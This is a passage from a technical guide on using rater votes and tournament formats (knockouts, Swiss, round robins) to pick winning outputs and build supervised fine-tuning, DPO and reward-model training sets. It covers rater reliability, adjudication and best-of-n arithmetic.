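At the pace of the *TASTE* panels, five votes on each of the studio's 420 matches would take 14 hours. The studio's specification allows the same time for one two-minute vote per match. That single vote would have to be 90% reliable to do as well as the five quick ones.

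These estimates are too optimistic, though, because they assume that every match is equally hard. Suppose that half the matches are toss-ups and half are clearer. To produce the same overall agreement of 62.4%, each rater must be right about 85% of the time on the clearer matches. A majority of three is then right in 72% of all matches, and a majority of five in 74%, instead of 84% and 90%. (Errors in toss-ups do little harm, since the two candidates are about equally good.)

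Raters can also make the same mistakes. The calculation measures how often a majority finds the shared view, which may itself be wrong. If an attractive layout leads designers to the less useful poster in 10% of matches, a majority of five picks the better poster 82% of the time. Adding more votes from the same kind of rater cannot raise this above 90%, but better instructions or different raters might.

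### Why votes split

A 2–1 vote may mean that one rater was careless, that the better candidate is only slightly better, or that the raters want different things. More votes help a lot if the cause is random carelessness, and somewhat if the candidates are close in quality. If the raters have opposed tastes, additional votes mostly show which group has more members on the panel.

#### Carelessness

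Golden questions and repeated pairs each catch some careless raters that the other misses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both methods in a study where annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. The golden questions showed two identical answers, and the repeats showed an earlier pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed. In 24 repeats, annotators gave the same rating for similarity of meaning 19 times and were never more than one point off. But alpha between annotators was only 0.329 for meaning. When raters are individually consistent but disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards.

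Raters can be inconsistent without being careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A team should therefore worry about a rater who reverses clear choices, not one who sometimes reverses close ones.

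The *TASTE* designers don't seem to have been careless. Zhu and colleagues report no cycles within any single designer's votes, whereas random clicking would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of sets of four images.

#### A weak shared preference

When the candidates are close, raters tend to call the winner only slightly better, and they may choose differently when they see the same pair again. Two designers who disagree on one pair also agree on the next, so the disagreements aren't tied to particular people. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on training reward models for video, argues that making raters choose between clips of similar quality adds noise to the data, and that a tie option doesn't fully solve this because a standard threshold for a tie is hard to define. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie,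 while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

#### Opposed tastes

In *DesignPref*, 106 of the 600 pairs split 10–10 or 11–9. If all 20 people had been independent and 75% reliable on every pair, only about 24 pairs would have split so evenly. Some of the extra 82 may simply have been close. But when 13 of the participants looked at the 106 pairs again, they kept 92.7% of their choices. (They could see their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to stick to them.)

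The raters' written reasons suggest that many of their disagreements came from taste. Raters looking at the same screen disagreed about whether the theme should be light or dark, or whether there should be more or fewer options. Peng and colleagues randomly split the prompts into two halves and scored each rater's reasons separately in each half. The scores correlated between halves at 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. Each rater therefore tended to give similar kinds of reasons across different screens, which careless raters would be unlikely to do.

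Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers did not form opposed groups, because such groups would produce more cycles than random voting and the study found fewer. But opposed groups need not produce cycles. If four designers shared one ranking and a fifth always reversed it, the majority would never form a cycle, and the mean tau would be 0.2, close to the strongest results in *TASTE*. On each of the five criteria judged by the aesthetics panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer. The same was true of one designer on the description panel for three of four criteria. These two designers may have had different tastes, or they may just have been less reliable.

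To look for groups of raters with similar tastes, a team can calculate agreement separately for each pair of raters. If two designers agree with each other 80% of the time, the other two also agree 80% of the time, and agreement across the groups is only 40%, the groups probably have opposed tastes. This calculation needs more than the pilot's 20 pairs of outputs, but the team can repeat it as tournament votes come in.

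### Choosing a remedy

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater fails golden questions or reverses clear choices on repeated pairs | Carelessness | Retrain or replace the rater and collect those votes again |
| Most votes are "slightly better", and the dissenter changes from pair to pair | Weak shared preference | Add votes in matches that matter, or accept either candidate |
| The same people take the same sides in many matches and don't change their minds | Opposed tastes | Choose one audience, or make a curated set for each taste |
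| Comments mention a fact that other raters missed | Oversight | Discuss the match or send it to an adjudicator |

#### Adjudication and discussion

An adjudicator is an additional expert who decides the matches on which other raters disagree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists adjudication among the standard ways to merge several people's labels, along with majority voting and statistical models. Suppose two designers vote on every match, each with 75% reliability, and an adjudicator with 90% reliability decides the 37.5% of matches on which they differ. The result is right 90% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five such designers, but it takes only about 2.4 votes per match. The adjudicator never sees the 6% of matches that both designers get wrong.

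Having a senior person settle disputes between raters is a good use of their time if the disputes are about quality. If the disputes are about taste, the adjudicator's taste decides more than a third of the matches, and the model may learn one person's preferences while the team believes it has consulted three people.

Discussion works best for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a poster's small print is legible at its printed size. It can also bring raters' standards closer together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts, no two annotators' first scores correlated above 0.25. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.678. That was higher than either's correlation with their own first scores, so their standards had probably shifted. A shared standard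 isn't necessarily better, and the most senior or confident person in a group discussion may set it.

Votes cast after a discussion are no longer independent, so the team should calculate agreement from the votes cast beforehand. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of how AI agents work on software, two reviewers labelled the same 32 records, and the paper reports their pre-adjudication agreement. Adjudication then covered 110 differences and changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels.

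#### Weighting raters by reliability

If some raters are better than others, the better raters' votes should count for more, but it is hard to identify them when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records that contained mistakes. Their method, usually called Dawid–Skene, infers each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters.

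Suppose that Ana agrees with Ben and with Cleo on 66% of matches each, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on 58%. If their errors are independent and each rater is right more than half the time, Ana must be right 90% of the time and the other two 70% each. When Ben and Cleo both vote against Ana, her vote alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for her choice, and their two votes give odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, against it. Ana is therefore right in 62% of such matches, so her vote should prevail. Following her raises overall accuracy from 87%, under majority voting, to 90%.

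With more raters, a computer finds the reliabilities by repetition. As *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, describes the procedure, it runs as follows:

1. Estimate the correct answer for each item from the votes.
2. Calculate each rater's error rate against those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule is met.

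How much Dawid–Skene improves on majority voting depends on how much raters differ. In a simulation of labelling shop products, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting. Without the deliberately bad raters, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points. A panel of screened designers is more like the second case, and there is no true label to recover from its votes.

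*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that the method beats majority voting when most raters are careless but does worse when items are of two types and some raters are experts in only one. In that case, the method gives those raters most of the weight on both types. On a poster panel, the designer who is best at typography could end up deciding matches about colour.

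The method also treats disagreement with the group as error. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this kind of inference "a popularity contest for labels". If four designers like minimal posters and one likes ornate ones, the fifth will get a low weight however carefully they vote. Zhu and colleagues suggest weighting or a second round of annotation for their two outlying designers, rather than excluding them. It seems better to start with the second round, because repeating pairs can show whether a designer votes inconsistently or just has different taste.

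Ordinary Dawid–Skene also treats each match as a separate question and ignores that the same poster appears in several. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) estimates a ranking from paired comparisons while also learning each rater's quality. Either approach needs many votes per rater. For a first project with four or five screened designers, equal weights are simpler and probably almost as good.

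#### Dropping matches or separating tastes

Another option is to ignore unclear results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only comparisons in which the rater had called one answer much better, because weaker preferences were unstable. This left 291 of the 673 pairs in which the rater had a preference. In a knockout, a team can draw lots when two posters are about equal, or leave out a prompt when raters can't agree on its final. But if the team drops a prompt whenever tastes differ, the curated set will contain only posters that nobody objects to.

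When two groups of raters have opposed tastes, the team can let each group run its own brackets and build a separate curated set from each. This doubles the number of matches and makes sense only if the team can serve different outputs to different users. If all the posters are for one festival, it is better to recruit raters who know the festival's audience.

The evidence on how much modeling raters separately improves predictions is mixed. In *DesignPref*, a model trained on one designer's 360 votes predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time, while one trained on all 20 designers' 7,200 votes did so 57.5% of the time. But Peng and colleagues later built a predictor that started from other people's votes and was right 61.1% of the time for a new user. Learning from eight of the user's own choices raised this only to 62.1%, so most of the predictor's accuracy came from taste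 that users shared.

### Keeping the votes

A bracket has to pick a winner even when raters disagree, but a record of only the winners doesn't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 one. Some reward-model training methods use that difference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of annotators who preferred each answer, so a 3–2 vote becomes 0.6 instead of a win. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does much the same and counts a tie as half a vote for each side.

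Disagreement between raters is most worth keeping when it reflects taste. If some of the audience prefers light themes and some prefers dark ones, a majority vote hides that difference. Disagreement caused by carelessness is just noise and gives no information about the posters. Vote shares from small panels are also crude. With three raters, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a 2–1 vote is poor evidence that a third of designers would disagree.

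In Jha's study, the two experts agreed with each other, and the two crowd workers agreed with each other, on 2,885 pairs of answers. The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Random error could explain all of this disagreement, though it is easy to mistake for a difference between experts and other people. If all four raters had shared one view and followed it with 75% reliability, two unanimous pairs of raters would have chosen opposite winners 18% of the time.

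Jha could do the analysis because the dataset recorded each rater's votes. Two of the four datasets in the study had discarded the raters' identities. Storing identities takes almost no effort, so the studio should save one row per vote, recording the designer's code, the two posters, the side each appeared on, the answer, the time taken and any comment. It should put an adjudicator's decision in a separate column and leave the original votes unchanged.

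## Choosing the tournament format

If a single vote is right only about 75% of the time, a project must decide how to divide a limited number of votes among its candidates. The format determines which candidates are compared and how many matches each prompt needs. A curated set needs only a winner for each prompt, so it is better to use a format that stops collecting votes on candidates that have already lost.

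### Four formats on the same eight posters

Call the posters A to H in order of true quality, with A the best, and suppose for now that the better poster wins every match. For the first round, the software randomly pairs A with B, C with F, D with G and E with H.

In a knockout, A, C, D and E win these matches and the other four posters leave. A then beats C, D beats E, and A beats D in the final. Each match removes one poster, so finding a winner takes seven matches, in three rounds. A knockout doesn't reliably rank the posters below first place. D reached the final, but B, the second-best poster, left in the first round because it happened to meet A.

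In double elimination, a poster is out only after its second loss. The first-round winners carry on as before, while the losers enter a second bracket, where B beats F and G beats H. C and E join this bracket after losing in the main one, and B beats E while C beats G. B then beats C, and next beats D, which lost the final of the main bracket. B meets A in the grand final, and A wins. Seven posters have now lost twice each, so there have been 14 matches, played over six rounds. If B had won the grand final, both posters would have had one loss, and a 15th match would have decided between them.

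In a round robin, every poster meets every other. A finishes with seven wins, B with six, and so on down to H with none, which gives a complete ranking after 28 matches. No match depends on the result of another, so raters can vote on them in any order.

In the Swiss format, every poster plays every round. After each round, the software pairs posters that have similar records and haven't met. In the second round, A beats C, D beats E, B beats F and G beats H. In the third, A beats D, and suppose that B beats C, E beats G and F beats H. A then has three wins, B, D and E have two, C, F and G have one, and H has none. First and last place are right, but C, the third-best poster, is level with F and G. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, report that with eight players, three rounds and no errors, the format typically gets the top and bottom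 places right but not the middle.

| Format | Matches for eight | Matches for *n* | Rounds for eight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | *n* − 1 | 3 | A winner |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 2*n* − 2 or 2*n* − 1 | 6 or 7 | A winner and a good runner-up |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | *n*/2 per round | 3 | A winner and a rough order |
| Round robin | 28 | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 7 | A complete ranking |

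A three-round Swiss tournament is no better than a knockout for choosing a winner among eight posters. Unbeaten posters always meet each other, so the poster that finishes with three wins would also have won a knockout with the same draw. The other five matches only rank posters that have already lost. A poster can recover from an unlucky loss only if there is a fourth round.

Extra rounds don't leave raters waiting for individual matches to finish, because they can vote on the first round for all 500 prompts before starting the second.

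### The draw, byes, ties and cycles

Sports organisers often seed a knockout by placing the strongest entrants far apart so that they can't meet early. Sziklai, Biró and Csató simulated 32-player tournaments in *The efficacy of tournament designs* (2021) and found that seeding makes little difference unless the organiser has an unrealistically good ranking. Eight posters from one model come with no ranking. An automatic scorer could provide one, but its scores would then affect which posters survive.

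A random draw for each prompt is therefore the best default. The team should also have no control over the draw. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) reviews research on how easily an organiser can change the winner of a knockout by rearranging the bracket.

If only six posters pass the filter, two of them get a bye, which is a free pass to the second round. If all six are equally good, each poster with a bye has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, while each of the others has a 1 in 8 chance. Generating two more posters removes the need for byes. If that isn't possible, the software should assign the byes at random.

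An odd number of votes settles any match, but a round robin or Swiss tournament can end with several posters on the same number of wins. Chess has two standard tie-breaks. The Buchholz score adds up the wins of a player's opponents, and the Sonneborn–Berger score counts only the opponents the player beat. In the Swiss example above, B's opponents have five wins in total, D's have six and E's have three, so Buchholz puts D second, although B is better. When the tie is for first place, an extra match between the tied posters is more direct.

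Cycles are harder to deal with, because they make the winner of a knockout depend on the draw. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat the other five posters, the cycle is visible in a round robin, where the three finish with six wins each, but not in a knockout.

Eight candidates give more opportunities for cycles than the sets of four that Zhu and colleagues used, but a cycle does little harm to a curated set. If designers prefer poster A to B, B to C, and C to A, but prefer all three to the rest, any of the three is a reasonable training example.

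### How many candidates to draw

Suppose a model makes nine posters for a brief and someone sets one aside at random. Each of the nine is equally likely to be the best, so the one set aside is the best 1/9 of the time. The other 8/9 of the time, the best of the remaining eight beats it. In general, the true best of *n* candidates beats a fresh sample from the same model with probability

*n* / (*n* + 1)

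This gives 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% for 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that these are upper limits. The figures are lower when two outputs can be equally good.

It also assumes that the tournament finds the best poster. The table below shows how often the winner of a knockout is better than a fresh sample when each vote has a 75% chance of favouring the better poster, however close the two are in quality.

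| Candidates | Matches | No errors | Three votes a match | One vote a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 61% | 58% |
| 4 | 3 | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| 8 | 7 | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| 16 | 15 | 94% | 87% | 80% |

These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic. Real voters make most of their mistakes when two posters are close, and those mistakes cost little.

Going from 8 to 16 candidates increases the number of matches from 7 to 15 and raises the winner's chance of beating a fresh sample by five to seven percentage points. Adding candidates can be a better use of votes than asking more people about each match. With 16 candidates and one vote per match, a tournament takes 15 votes and the winner beats a fresh sample 80% of the time. Eight candidates with three votes per match give the same result but take 21 votes.

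Staying with eight candidates is practical because raters can look over eight posters on one sheet more easily than 16, and because a single vote per match doesn't show whether raters agree. Four may be enough when candidates take a long time to read, as discharge letters do.

### How often the best candidate wins

A stricter test of a format is how often it picks the best candidate. Suppose the best candidate wins any single vote with probability 0.75, and the other seven are equally good. With one vote per match, the best candidate wins all three matches, and therefore the tournament, with probability 0.75³, or 42%. Deciding each match by a majority of three votes raises its chance of winning a match to 84% and the tournament to 60%. With five votes per match, these figures are 90% and 72%.

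In a round robin with one vote a match, the best candidate wins an average of 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 matches. Each rival averages 0.25 wins against the best candidate and 3 against the other six, for a total of 3.25. Despite this average lead of two wins, the best candidate comes first only about 54% of the time if the team breaks ties by drawing lots, because any of the seven rivals may get lucky.

| Plan for eight candidates | Votes | Best candidate wins |
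|---|---|---|
| Knockout, 1 vote a match | 7 | 42% |
| Swiss, three rounds, 1 vote a match | 12 | 42% |
| Double elimination, 1 vote a match | 14 or 15 | 54% |
| Knockout, 1 vote, then 3, then 5 | 15 | 57% |
| Knockout, 3 votes a match | 21 | 60% |
| Round robin, 1 vote a match | 28 | 54% |
| Knockout, 3 votes, then 5, then 7 | 29 | 70% |
| Knockout, 5 votes a match | 35 | 72% |

A round robin does worse than a three-vote knockout, although it uses more votes, because most of its votes are on matches between the other candidates. The round robin has only seven votes on matches involving the best candidate, while the knockout has nine if that candidate reaches the final.

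Plans that add votes in later rounds are especially efficient. Adding one vote to every first-round match takes four votes, while adding one to the final takes only one. The best candidate has to get through both rounds, so a more reliable final helps it as much as a more reliable first round. Reversing the order, with five votes per match in the first round, then three, then one, gives the same 57% but takes 27 votes instead of 15.

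#### The theory of noisy comparisons

This idea comes from computer science. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how many comparisons it takes to find the largest of N numbers when each comparison may be wrong. Without errors, N − 1 comparisons are enough. An obvious way to handle errors is to repeat every comparison until the chance of a mistake anywhere in the tournament is at most Q, which takes on the order of N log(N/Q) comparisons.

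Feige and colleagues proved that finding the maximum takes a number of comparisons proportional to N log(1/Q), while sorting takes a number proportional to N log(N/Q). So as the field grows, a full ranking needs more votes per candidate, but picking a winner doesn't.

Their method is a knockout with one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on, which they liken to the American basketball playoffs. Each round has half as many matches as the one before, so the total stays below three comparisons per candidate, whatever the size of the bracket. An organiser can make failure less likely by multiplying the number of comparisons in every round by the same factor.

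The proof assumes that errors are independent and that every comparison is right more than half the time. If designers share a mistaken preference, both assumptions fail, and extra votes in the final make the wrong result more likely.

A tournament can use fewer comparisons if the winner only has to be nearly the best. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) modifies the knockout to find such a winner with a number of comparisons proportional to (*n*/ε²) log(1/δ), where ε is how far the winner may fall short of the best and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons, so finding the very best of several similar posters takes many comparisons.

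### A wrong winner may still be good

For training data, whether the winner is good enough to imitate often matters more than whether it is the best candidate. Picking the second-best of eight posters is hardly a failure if the top two are both good.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed knockouts in which every candidate is either correct or incorrect. The same reasoning applies to posters that are either usable or unusable. Let *p* be the chance that a poster entering a round is usable, and let *c* be the chance that a usable poster beats an unusable one. The chance that a poster leaving the round is usable is then

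*p* + (2*c* − 1)(*p* − *p*²)

Suppose that half the posters are usable and that *c* is 0.75. With one vote a match, the chance that a surviving poster is usable rises to 62.5% after the first round, 74% after the second and 84% after the third and final round. With three votes a match, the winner is usable 92% of the time. Selection can't do as much for a weak model. If only a fifth of the posters are usable, one vote a match gives a usable winner 50% of the time.

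Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct winner approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, even with a fixed number of votes per match. They assume that the model sometimes produces a correct candidate and that a vote between any correct candidate and any incorrect one is right more than half the time. They acknowledge that the second condition is restrictive. For example, it would fail if most designers preferred an attractive poster with the wrong date to a plain one with the right date.

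They also give a limit on the chance of failure when the number of votes grows too. With *N* candidates, *K* votes per match and a chance *g* that any one candidate is correct, the chance of failure is at most

(1 − *g*)^*N* + ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ × e^(−2*K*(*c* − 0.5)²)

The first term covers the case in which no candidate is correct, and the second covers the case in which a correct one loses. The half-brackets mean rounding up. This limit is too loose to help plan a small tournament, for which the round-by-round formula is more useful. With eight candidates and *c* at 0.75, the second term is above 1 until each match has nine votes, so the limit guarantees nothing for three or five.

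*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a related result for round robins. If acceptable candidates win all their matches against unacceptable ones, the candidate with the most wins is always acceptable. For example, if three of eight posters are usable, each usable one beats all five unusable ones, while an unusable one can win at most four matches. Mistakes in matches between two usable posters don't change whether the winner is usable.

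A knockout gives the same guarantee, because only another usable poster can eliminate a usable one. The guarantee is therefore no reason to run 28 matches instead of seven.

Round robins have an advantage when voters consistently get particular pairs wrong. In a knockout, one such match can remove the best candidate. Chen and colleagues also analysed a league, which picks the candidate with the highest average win rate, so the best candidate can still win despite a few such mistakes. But in their experiments with language models answering graduate-level science questions, the league was sometimes slightly better than the knockout and sometimes slightly worse. With 16 candidates, comparing each one with four or five opponents did about as well as comparing it with all 15.

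### What experiments show about formats

Most experiments on tournament formats measure the quality of a whole ranking, but choosing a curated set doesn't require one. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with known values and scored each method by how well its estimates correlated with those values. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs, then chooses the pairs whose results are hardest to predict.

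They report that, with about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain did better than fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs, and also better than a full round robin of 4,950 comparisons, whose correlation was around 0.96. In a second experiment, with budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, repeated round robins did clearly better than Swiss InfoGain only above 15,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry method overtook Swiss InfoGain only above 17,500 and matched the round robins at about 20,000.

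It isn't clear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain needs. The paper gives about 550 in the first experiment but an average of "fewer than 2500" in the second. Its reported savings, 83% relative to 15,000 comparisons and 86% relative to 17,500, both imply about 2,500. Even at that number, the method would need about half as many comparisons as one full round robin.

These results are relevant to a team that wants to rank many items, for example to train a reward model. They have little bearing on choosing one poster from eight, because a method that improves the whole ranking also uses votes to separate fifth place from sixth.

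Other work supports the Swiss format for long rankings. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, ranked 150 candidates per query with 1,500 comparisons instead of the 11,175 in a full round robin. Only about 6% of pairs ended up in a different order. Sziklai and colleagues found the Swiss format the most accurate for a given number of matches, particularly for ranking all 32 players.

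They also found that repeating the same match is wasteful, which seems to count against three-vote knockouts. But they gave every round the same three games, tested players of graded strength, and emphasized rankings, whereas the calculation above covers only first place and assumes seven equal rivals. A team that expects a different spread of quality can simulate its own tournament in a few lines of code.

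#### Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments

Guan and Du tested formats for choosing a winner, using the knockout of eight solutions in which model judges vote on separate aspects. Each match had five judges, and each judge saw the two solutions in both orders. If a judge's preference changed with the order, the software assigned that judge's vote at random.

One task was to complete a legal chess move. With solutions written by GPT-5.2, the method got 70.0% right, compared with 62.0% when the same judges approved or rejected each solution separately and 61.7% when a judge was asked five times per match which solution was better overall. So comparing solutions and dividing the judgment into aspects both helped. Human raters may not need separate questions, though, because one model asked five times may repeat its mistakes more than five designers would.

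The draw had a small effect on the chess task, where scores ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% over five random draws. Guan and Du consider this kind of variation small compared with the differences between methods, but on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest, scores ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the lowest only equalled the score from approving solutions separately.

The choice among the formats that need fewer matches also mattered little. On the chess task, the knockout scored 70.0%, the three-round Swiss 70.3% and double elimination 72.3%. On a second task, choosing a strong chess move, the knockout did best with GPT-5.2 and double elimination did worst. The near-tie between the knockout and the Swiss is expected, because both formats pick the same winner from the same draw.

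A full round robin did better, at 75.7%. The eight solutions included a correct one for 80% of the problems, so the round robin recovered more than half of the correct answers that the knockout missed. But it used 140 judgments per problem, compared with 35 for the knockout, and Guan and Du didn't test a knockout with the same number of judgments.

All the judges were models, and most of the tasks had a right answer. On the chess task, the judges' majority preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, making it more reliable than one designer's vote on a poster. Each judge's preferences were also free of cycles in 89% to 98% of sets of three. With human panels that agree less, the results may depend more on the draw and improve more with extra votes.

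### Cost and choice

With 500 prompts, eight candidates and three votes a match, a knockout takes 500 × 7 × 3 = 10,500 votes. The *TASTE* designers cast about 150 votes an hour and earned about $90 an hour, so at those rates the knockout would take 70 hours and cost $6,300. If the third designer votes only when the first two disagree, the total falls to roughly 8,500 votes and $5,100.

Raising the number of votes per match from one to three to five over successive rounds takes 7,500 votes and costs $4,500. A round robin with one vote per match takes 14,000 votes and costs $8,400. These figures are for images, which designers can judge quickly. If a nurse needs two minutes to compare two discharge letters, the 10,500 votes take 350 hours and cost $31,500 at the same hourly pay.

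For most curated sets, the best choice is a knockout of eight with a random draw and more votes in the later rounds. Collecting three votes in every match takes more of the raters' time but shows how much they agree throughout the bracket. Double elimination makes sense if the team also wants a dependable runner-up. A round robin is practical with four candidates because it needs only six matches. It is the right choice for a pilot that checks for cycles or a project that needs many winner–loser pairs. The Swiss format is best kept for ranking dozens of candidates or more.

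## Building the training set from the results

When the brackets end, the hospital has one winning letter and seven losing letters for each note, along with the votes. It has to decide which letters to train on, which prompts to leave out and what to store.

### What to keep

For SFT, the simplest choice is to keep only the winner, so that each prompt contributes one example.

Keeping two or three letters per note gives the model more examples, but a knockout doesn't reliably rank the letters below first place. Even if the better letter wins every match, the second-best one reaches the final only 4 times in 7. A team that wants several letters per note should have reviewers approve each one instead of relying on how far it advanced in the tournament. The team should also limit the number of letters per note, so that easy notes with many good letters don't dominate the set.

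Reward models and DPO learn from pairs, so they need losing answers as well as winning ones. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, ran a tournament with a reward model as the judge, and built 20,000 pairs for DPO. Their reward model reads a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the two answers and ignores the checklist if it seems misleading. For comparison, they repeated the selection with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. They also tried SFT on the winning answers with one of their two models.

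The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model.

| Selector | Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Qwen3 8B, DPO | Qwen3 8B, SFT on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 12.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 19.0% | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| C2 reward model | 25.0% | 40.9% | 41.3% |

Leaving out the losers hurt Qwen3 only slightly. SFT, which trains only on the winners, did slightly better than DPO on one measure and about 2 points worse on two others. The better selector improved every result, so accurate judging was worthwhile. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute Qwen3's smaller gains to its less varied answers. They didn't compare the tournament with other ways of choosing pairs, so their results don't show how much the format itself helped.

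### A minimum standard

The best of eight unfit letters is still unfit, and SFT would teach the model to imitate it.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that improving the preferred answer in each training pair helped more than widening its quality lead over the rejected one. With similar leads, better preferred answers raised the trained model's AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. With identical preferred answers, a wider lead raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. SFT trains only on preferred answers, so their quality probably matters at least as much there.

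#### An accept-or-reject vote

The most direct check is a final vote on each winner. A nurse who took no part in the tournament reads the note and the winning letter, but not the losing letters, and decides whether the hospital could send the winning letter unchanged.

Suppose this nurse accepts 90% of usable letters and 20% of unusable ones. If 420 of 500 winners are usable, the nurse accepts 378 usable letters and 16 unusable ones, so 96% of the accepted letters are usable. If only 250 winners are usable, the nurse accepts 225 usable letters and 50 unusable ones, and the share is 82%. Having a second nurse check the 275 accepted letters raises the share to 95%, if the two nurses make independent mistakes.

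The hospital can also compare each winner with the letter its staff sent for that note. A winner that beats this letter is probably at least as good as current practice. The experts still only have to compare letters, but this check works only if the old letters were good enough.

When a task has a right answer, the team should check correctness before quality. To prepare its reasoning examples for SFT, *T-pro 2.0* removed wrong solutions to mathematics problems and kept the highest-scoring of the rest. For open-ended questions, it kept whichever of the three highest-scoring answers had the shortest reasoning.

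#### A required margin

If a team instead kept only prompts whose final ended 3–0, it could be more confident that each winner is better than the loser, but both letters could still be bad. The rule would also discard 56% of prompts if each vote had a 75% chance of favouring the better letter. Many of the discarded finals would be between two good letters, either of which would do for SFT.

Margins are more useful for choosing pairs, because DPO and reward-model training both depend on the loser being worse, and a 3–0 result is right much more often than a 2–1 result, as shown earlier.

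### Pairs from a bracket

A bracket of eight has seven matches, which give seven observed preferences. Five more follow by transitivity. For example, if A beats C and C beats F, then A should be better than F. The draw used earlier gives the following pairs.

| Round | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| First | A over B, C over F, D over G, E over H | None |
| Second | A over C, D over E | A over F, D over H |
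| Final | A over D | A over E, A over G, A over H |

Each round adds four pairs, for a total of 12 out of a possible 28. In general, a full bracket of *n* candidates gives (*n*/2) × log₂ *n* pairs.

*T-pro 2.0* builds its reward-model data this way. A model judge with no answer of its own in the bracket compares each pair in both orders, and the developers discard pairs on which its choice depends on the order. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.533 when trained without the inferred pairs and 0.587 with them on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out the best answer. The score rose in all five categories reported. The developers didn't test whether the same number of extra judged pairs would have helped more.

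#### When inferred pairs are unsafe

Inferred pairs are less reliable than observed ones when votes are noisy. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C in matches of one vote each, that each vote has a 75% chance of being right, and that all orders of the three were equally likely beforehand. The probability that A is better than C is then 68%. With three votes per match, an observed pair is right 84% of the time and an inferred pair 77%.

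A single wrong result can also spoil several pairs. In the table above, four of the 12 pairs depend on the final, so the team shouldn't treat the pairs as independent evidence.

Inference also fails when preferences form cycles, which are more common among close candidates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had model judges compare answers from sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed cycles on about 4% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Eight letters from one model are more like the answers from similar models.

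Keeping only the results on which the judge is consistent in both orders removes most cycles, but it can also remove most of the data. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries left after this filter contained a cycle, but in the worst case only 117 of 800 sets were left. *ELSPR* (2025) finds cycles in a graph of a judge's preferences and removes them from the training data, but a knockout has too few matches to contain any cycles.

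To check the inferred pairs, the team can have experts vote on about 100 of them. If the experts agree with the inferred winners nearly as often as with the winners in a similar sample of observed pairs, the inferred pairs are probably safe to use. Otherwise, the team should drop them.

#### Which pairs to train on

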